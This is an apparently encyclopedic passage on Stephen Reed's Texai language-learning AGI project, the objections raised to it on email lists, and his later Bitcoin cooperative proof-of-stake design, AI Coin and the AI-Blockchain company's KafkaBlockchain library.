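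The paper ends with a conversation about the sentence "The book is on neuroscience". Reed wrote it as a use case for future experiments, to show how teaching should work, and it is not a record of the program running. In it, Texai objects that neuroscience is not a place. The mentor explains that the book is about neuroscience, and Texai asks whether the same holds for other sciences and then for other topics. After learning that it does, Texai takes "the book is on fire" to mean a book about fire. The mentor corrects this, but Texai makes the same mistake with "on my to-do list", and the mentor has to explain that "the book" stands for the task of reading it.

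Reed's invented student generalizes well, but each generalization creates errors that somebody has to notice and correct. Common words such as "on" have many uses, so the program might need a great many lessons. The conversation also depends on words like "metonymy" and "entail", which a minimal English would be unlikely to include. Mentors would have to teach the program a lot before it could learn this way.

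### Progress on the code

In his first nine months Reed mostly collected and stored knowledge. The message that Ben Goertzel quoted in April 2007 describes a database that had slowed down as it grew past 20 million statements. In tests, a different database ran very fast with fewer than 100,000 statements. Reed therefore planned to split his 27 million rows into about 300 pieces of roughly 90,000 each and spread them over a network of cooperating programs. For the time being, the programs would all run on his one desktop computer. By the time of the AGI-09 paper he was using another storage system, divided so that each part fit into two gigabytes of memory.

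The grammar took longer. Reed planned to work through the linguist Rodney Huddleston's textbook of English grammar, using its example phrases as tests. In December 2007 he wrote that reading about other people's approaches generally took priority over coding, because it was easy to spend too long on a method that someone else had already improved on. Reed (2008) reported in September that he had just spent six weeks rewriting the grammar engine for the third time, to fix an "unsoundness". The new version was fast enough that he hoped one modern computer might parse controlled English at more than five words per second, which he believed was faster than a person. He also hoped to show that the program understood a text by having it answer questions about the text.

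It is unclear when he stopped working on the code. In 2012, six years after he started, the bootstrap dialog system was still the first thing he intended to build, according to his speaker biography on Sched. The Org dates his next company, AI-Blockchain, to 2014.

### Objections on the email lists

Jim Lewis, a member of the Google group where Reed posted his roadmap, said that building a large knowledge base by hand went against everything he believed about AGI. He argued that developers should program a system to acquire knowledge instead of programming the knowledge itself. Reed replied that he too wanted a program that could learn from a wider group than programmers, logicians and philosophers. He hypothesized that a small hand-written vocabulary would be enough for the program to learn the rest in conversation. This answers the complaint about relying on experts but only partly answers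 the one about learning, because mentors would still supply the knowledge piece by piece and Reed would still have to write the procedures for generalizing from it.

Mahoney objected to writing the rules of language by hand. He pointed out in September 2008 that when Cyc encountered a sentence it could not parse, or a word used in a new way, it had no way to update its rules, as people easily do. Reed agreed about Cyc. He was also writing Texai's first rules by hand, but he stored them in the knowledge base like any other statement so that mentors could add to them. For instance, a mentor could teach Texai that "on the table" sometimes refers to negotiating.

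Mahoney wanted programs to learn language statistically from large amounts of text. In another exchange on the list, he had argued that a knowledge base for AGI would be too large for people to comprehend, and that "Models that are simple enough to debug are too simple to scale." Texai depended on the opposite assumption, that a system people could debug could also scale. It kept its tree of interpretations after parsing a sentence so that a mentor could ask why a grammar rule had not applied.

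Mike Tintner, also on the AGI list, thought the hardest problems began when a program had to connect one sentence with the next. He offered a short passage in which a man sits down in a carriage, his "grim reflection" stares at him through the window, and a train starts to move. He said a reader needs a complex model of train travel to follow it. Reed suggested that the window could help the program choose a railroad car over a horse-drawn carriage, if the knowledge base recorded that railroad cars have windows and typical horse-drawn carriages do not. He said a mentor could teach the phrase about the staring reflection as a special case. He admitted that he was not yet giving such passages much attention. His answers somewhat support Tintner's view, since each depends on someone having entered the right fact beforehand.

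Tintner also argued that people master language in stages, beginning with sentences like "John sit". Reed wanted the program to have adult competence within a very small range of English, not to imitate a baby or a child. Mentors would then widen that range step by step.

### What language models have since settled

Mahoney argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009) that modeling text well is as hard as AI, because it requires solving the same problems as translation or speech recognition. Language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, have largely supported his argument. They converse in ordinary English, follow long passages and write working programs without hand-written grammar rules. A current model easily distinguishes the meanings of "on" in "a book on neuroscience", "a book on fire" and "a book on a to-do list". Lewis was also right that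 programming the ability to learn would achieve more than programming knowledge.

The evidence favors Reed on whether a program needs to learn language in childlike stages. Developers don't have to take a language model from "John sit" to harder sentences in the order a child learns them. People do teach these models, by writing example answers and rating the models' own, but usually after the models have learned English from text. Reed had planned to give the lessons first and have the program read afterwards.

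None of this tests whether a small hand-coded subset of English can grow through conversation into the full language, and Reed reported no experiment on that. The nearest comparison, Cyc, is discouraging because it never began to learn for itself, according to Liu's 2025 account. But Cyc did not have Reed's mentors, so its failure does not rule out his design. Texai might also have had an advantage in correction. A mentor's lesson would have become an explicit statement that people could inspect and that stayed in the knowledge base, whereas correcting a language model in conversation does not ordinarily change the underlying model. But language models have removed the main reason to try Reed's approach, which was to get a program that understands English.

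### Safety and Friendly AI

Reed's writings about Texai mention Friendly AI once. In his 2008 answer about the Java server, he listed "programming safety (i.e. be Friendly and do not cause the host to crash)" among the things a programming system should understand. The capital letter suggests that he meant Yudkowsky's term, which was familiar on both email lists. He did not explain how a program would become Friendly, and he treated it as one more requirement of good programming, alongside not crashing the computer.

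The AGI-09 paper does not discuss the dangers of AI. It presents mentors as a source of knowledge and the control hierarchy as a way to organize agents, and describes neither as a safeguard. The encryption and identity checks that Reed planned for the network would have protected users' private information and recorded who had taught what, but would not have determined what goals a self-improving Texai pursued.

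## Blockchain networks run by cooperating agents: 2014 onward

In 2014 Reed proposed running Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, with a network of cooperating software agents. Bitcoin is a ledger of payments copied across thousands of computers, called nodes, with no company in charge. Each payment spreads from node to node, and groups of miners collect recent payments into blocks. In a method called proof-of-work, the groups compete to give their block an acceptable hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the block changes. Finding one takes an enormous number of guesses, but anyone can check it at once. The winner adds its block to the chain and earns new bitcoins and fees. If two groups win at about the same time, the chain forks, and nodes follow whichever branch has more work behind it. Because of the risk of forks, people often wait for about six blocks, or an hour, before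 they treat a payment as final. To rewrite an old payment, an attacker would have to redo all the work since then, faster than everyone else adds to it.

### The 2014 design

In *Bitcoin Cooperative Proof-of-Stake*, Reed (2014) estimated that this race had cost $490 million over the previous year, nearly all of it for electricity and for machines that could do nothing else. The volunteers who ran full nodes, which store and check the whole ledger, earned nothing, and their number was falling. Reed wanted the nodes to cooperate and to receive the money that went to miners. He planned to keep the blockchain's format, the total number of bitcoins and the schedule for issuing them.

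In his design a single program, the mint agent, creates every block. If Alice pays Bob, the following happens:

1. Alice's node records the payment in its own log and sends it straight to the mint, along with a hash of that log.
2. The mint records the arrival and sends back a hash of its own log, which now includes the payment.
3. The mint checks the payment and, if it is valid, broadcasts it to all full nodes with its time of arrival.
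4. Every ten minutes, on the clock, the mint puts the accepted payments into a block.
5. The other nodes build the same block from the same payments in the same order, and compare its hash with the mint's. They report any mismatch to an auditing agent.

The logs are tamper-evident because each hash depends on everything before it, so changing an old entry alters all the later hashes. After the exchange in the first two steps, Alice and the mint each hold a fingerprint of the other's log, so neither can rewrite its own history without contradicting the fingerprint the other holds. Reed credited the broader idea, that people can use an agent they don't trust if others can audit its work, to papers the computer scientist Nick Szabo wrote in the late 1990s.

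A single mint is an obvious target, and if it failed, the whole system would stop. Reed's remedy was to make it "nomadic". All nodes run identical software, so the mint can move by sending its current state in a signed message to another machine, which then takes over the role. About 100 fast, reliable machines, called super peers, would host the mint and the other main agents.

| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
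| Mint | Builds the blocks |
| Configuration | Chooses the super peers by measured performance and schedules the roles |
| Reward | Pays the nodes daily |
| Primary audit | Investigates mismatches and can ban nodes |
| Recovery | Replaces faulty super peers and can undo the last block |

Each full node would receive a fixed payment toward its running costs, plus a dividend in proportion to its stake, the bitcoins its owner had pledged. Super peers would also recover the cost of their equipment and advertising. The nodes would elect people to set the payment rules, and owners with more stake would have more votes.

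When the nodes detected misbehavior, they would also vote on it by stake, so an attacker could gain nothing by setting up thousands of nodes with no coins. Reed wrote that the system would keep working as long as fewer than half the nodes were faulty, whereas earlier methods without tamper-evident logs tolerated only a third. He took the one-half limit from a 2007 paper by Byung-Gon Chun and colleagues, but their result depends on a small trusted component that stops each machine from keeping two versions of its log, while Reed described logs kept by ordinary software on machines that strangers own. Chun and colleagues also counted machines, but Reed weighted votes by stake, so the limit would have to be half of the pledged stake. He did not rework the argument for either change.

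The design's clearest advantage was speed. Alice would get an acknowledgment in under a second, though her payment would enter the ledger only with the next block. In exchange, the network would be more centralized than the word "peer" implies. Reed expected a few brands to control most of the super peers, which would host both the mint and its auditor, even though he had complained that a few mining pools created most of Bitcoin's blocks.

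### How Bitcoin's developers responded

Reed had approached the developers a month earlier. In *Proof-of-Stake branch?* (Reed, 2014), he acknowledged that they prohibited replacing proof-of-work with proof-of-stake, in which influence depends on coins held. He asked whether creating a separate test version would do harm. He had also polled a Bitcoin forum, offering the prospect of 10% annual dividends. Of 31 voters, 12 said they would run the new program and 14 said they would run the old one to fight the change.

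The programmer Troy Benjegerdes told Reed to go ahead, since only a test would settle the matter, but not to call it Bitcoin. Another member asked whether a staked version could work with sidechains, separate ledgers that exchange coins with Bitcoin. Reed replied that he expected any sidechain that worked with Bitcoin to work unchanged with his version. He wanted to be able to call the result Bitcoin, with the "wasteful" mining gone and the rewards going to full nodes. At that point he planned to borrow from existing staked currencies, and the single mint came later.

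The most serious objection came from Mark Friedenbach, who had himself proposed protocols that gave stake a lesser role. He argued that in proof-of-stake "nothing is actually at stake". A miner who works on two branches of a fork has to divide costly computing power between them, but signing a block with coins uses up nothing, so a holder can sign every branch and collect the reward on whichever wins. If everyone does this, the network may never settle on one branch, and people can spend the same coins twice. He thought the proposed protections would only bring back the computing race. Where one block determines who signs the next, holders would try many versions of a block until one selected them. He concluded that stake must depend on some other source of enforced scarcity, such as proof-of-work, and asked whether Reed had a solution in mind.

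Gareth Williams suggested withholding the reward from anyone caught signing two competing blocks. Friedenbach answered that a cheater could hide the second block and reveal it later, forcing the network to rewrite its history. Williams replied that the original block would stand and the cheater would only lose the reward. Alex Mizrahi added that such penalties were an old idea, and that he had found pure proof-of-stake feasible in unpublished research. Reed did not answer Friedenbach in the thread.

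His paper answers this indirectly. It cites critics who had made the same point about staked currencies, and its single mint removes the usual temptation by leaving holders no competing branches to sign, but two gaps remain. The configuration agent chooses its own successor at random, and Reed doesn't explain how other nodes could check that the choice was random. A node that joins later also can't use proof of work to tell a genuine history from a forged one, because neither required any, so it has to trust the starting nodes listed in its software.

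Later experience counts against the strong form of Friedenbach's argument. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) agrees that an open network must generally measure influence by something scarce and costly, but counts staked coins as well as computing power. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, switched to proof-of-stake in 2022 and destroys part of the stake of anyone who signs conflicting blocks. This supports Reed's view that a large currency could do without mining. It provides little evidence about his particular design, since many stakeholders vote on Ethereum's blocks continuously, not only when something goes wrong.

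Reed announced the finished paper to the developers on May 20. In *Bitcoin Cooperative Proof-of-Stake whitpaper*, Reed (2014) called the idea "half-baked so to speak" because he had not yet written the code. He planned an early 2016 hard fork, a change of rules that splits the chain unless everyone adopts it. He would go ahead only after a year of public testing and with wide approval.

Three people replied on the developers' list. Nick Simpson warned that describing miners' pay as "wasting it on miners" would win Reed little support. Odinn agreed that the loss of full nodes was a problem, but thought that having an audit agent ban "misbehaving nodes" substituted "a sort of morality" for a mathematical solution. He feared it would tend to exclude certain groups, and suggested dropping stake and voting and just paying people to run full nodes. That would have kept the most popular part of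 the proposal without changing mining, though Odinn did not say where the money would come from. Benjamin Cordes thought the paper "not bad" but guaranteed that Bitcoin would never change so drastically, and advised Reed to launch his own currency. Reed had asked for comments on a separate forum, and did not respond to any of the three on the list.

The hard fork never happened. Bitcoin still used proof-of-work in July 2020, four years after Reed's date. In May 2021 its developers were still discussing proof-of-stake as a future change in the thread *Opinion on proof of stake in future*, which includes Tetrud (2021).

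### AI Coin

Reed did what Cordes had advised. On March 5, in a message to the same list titled *New paper* (Reed, 2015), he announced that a currency called AI Coin would launch on April 27. He signed the message as chief technology officer of AI Coin, Inc., and described the coin as embodying the principles in his paper.

AI Coin kept several of those principles. It had one version of the blockchain, nodes took turns adding blocks, and they replayed and signed one another's tamper-evident logs. Each node ran a copy of Bitcoin's software inside a program that controlled where payments and blocks went. But AI Coin did not use staking. Reed wrote that "network-wide algorithmic trustworthiness" provided the security directly, with a person overseeing operations.

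This was a large change, because in the paper stake gave a node its vote and kept out attackers with many fake identities. Certificates let AI Coin's nodes encrypt messages and prevented one node from impersonating another. However, the nodes signed the certificates themselves, so a certificate did not show that its owner was honest or had only one node. Without stake or mining, somebody would have to decide who could join. The human overseer could do that, but users would then have to trust the overseer, which Bitcoin was designed to make unnecessary.

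No available record confirms that AI Coin launched on the planned date, or shows what it traded for or how many people used it. Reed's company, Ai-Blockchain, did make some preparations. Its GitHub account, still named "ai-coin", holds copies of a Bitcoin wallet, a transaction lookup tool and a "faucet" that gives newcomers small amounts of a currency. A new currency would need all three, but other people wrote the originals.

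### AI-Blockchain

According to the IT History Society, Drew Hingorani and Reed founded AI-Blockchain in Hoboken, New Jersey, on October 10, 2014, five months before the AI Coin announcement. The shared GitHub account suggests that AI-Blockchain and AI Coin were one business under two names. The company moved from a public currency to software for other businesses, including software for payments and managing contracts.

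Its best-documented product is KafkaBlockchain, a free library for Apache Kafka. Kafka is open-source software that many large companies use to pass messages between programs and store them in order. Waehner, an employee of the Kafka company Confluent, explains how the library works in his July 2020 article *Apache Kafka and Blockchain*. Kafka already attaches a checksum to its data to detect accidental loss, but an attacker can write a false record with a correct checksum. The library therefore links messages with SHA-256, a standard hash that is very hard to forge, and can also encrypt them. The sample program stores the hash of the first message separately.

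As in Reed's earlier logs, a changed message no longer matches the later hashes. But someone who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, and a copy of the first hash alone would not reveal this. In the 2014 design, the fingerprints held by other nodes would have exposed such a change. A company using the library would need to keep copies of later hashes somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

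KafkaBlockchain has no mint, dividends or voting. It keeps the tamper-evident log from Reed's paper but leaves out agreement among strangers, which is harder to achieve. Waehner recommended it for use within a company, and recommended other systems where independent organizations must each verify the ledger. He also thought more than 95% of projects needed no blockchain.

Waehner and Reed's joint presentation from the same period, *Building a Secure, Tamper-Proof & Scalable Blockchain on Top of Apache Kafka*, included a live demonstration of the library. Its slides also claim that the company had a patented private blockchain, an electronic-signature product for contracts, and a team of over 100 developers and experts. They mention trial projects in online retail, healthcare and supply chains but name no customer. Waehner's article also calls the technology patented, but neither source gives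 a patent number. Motherbase's undated directory entry, *Ai-Blockchain*, estimates that the company had nine employees. Anyone can inspect the library, so it is much firmer evidence of what the company produced than the slides are.

The presentation is also Reed's latest public activity with a known date. Its slides list him as chief executive, while Confluent's page for the talk lists him as chief technology officer. An undated podcast, Cryptocurrencyteens' *#15 Interview with Drew Hingorani*, lists Hingorani as chief executive. Undated directory entries from Motherbase and from Craft (*Ai-Blockchain*) list the company as active, but no dated source shows what it or Reed was doing in 2025 or 2026.

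### Whether the blockchain work was part of the AGI plan

The Org describes AI-Blockchain as building the components needed "to bootstrap artificial general intelligence". On the jobs site Employbl, the company describes its mission as creating AGI "by conversation", with a dialog system for acquiring skills and a knowledge base that extends OpenCyc, WordNet and Wiktionary. Texai used the same three sources, and in 2012 Sched described Texai's dialog system in very similar terms. The company therefore probably inherited Texai's aim and much of its data, although it does not name Texai in the description. It adds that an "Expert System" was available through its website, mobile apps and Amazon's Alexa devices, but does not explain what the system could do.

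The connection between that aim and the blockchain is much weaker. Reed mentions neither Texai nor AGI in his 2014 paper or in his messages to Bitcoin's developers. The paper's agents resemble Texai's in that they form a hierarchy, have separate roles and run on computers that many people own. But they follow fixed procedures, and the design doesn't require them to learn or hold a conversation. Employbl's text mentions the payment network and the dialog system together but doesn't explain how either would help the other.

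Money may connect Texai to Reed's work on blockchains. Matt Mahoney had told Reed in 2008 that people would need a reason to install Texai, and a network that pays its nodes every day would give them one. Reed never wrote that this was why he took up blockchains.
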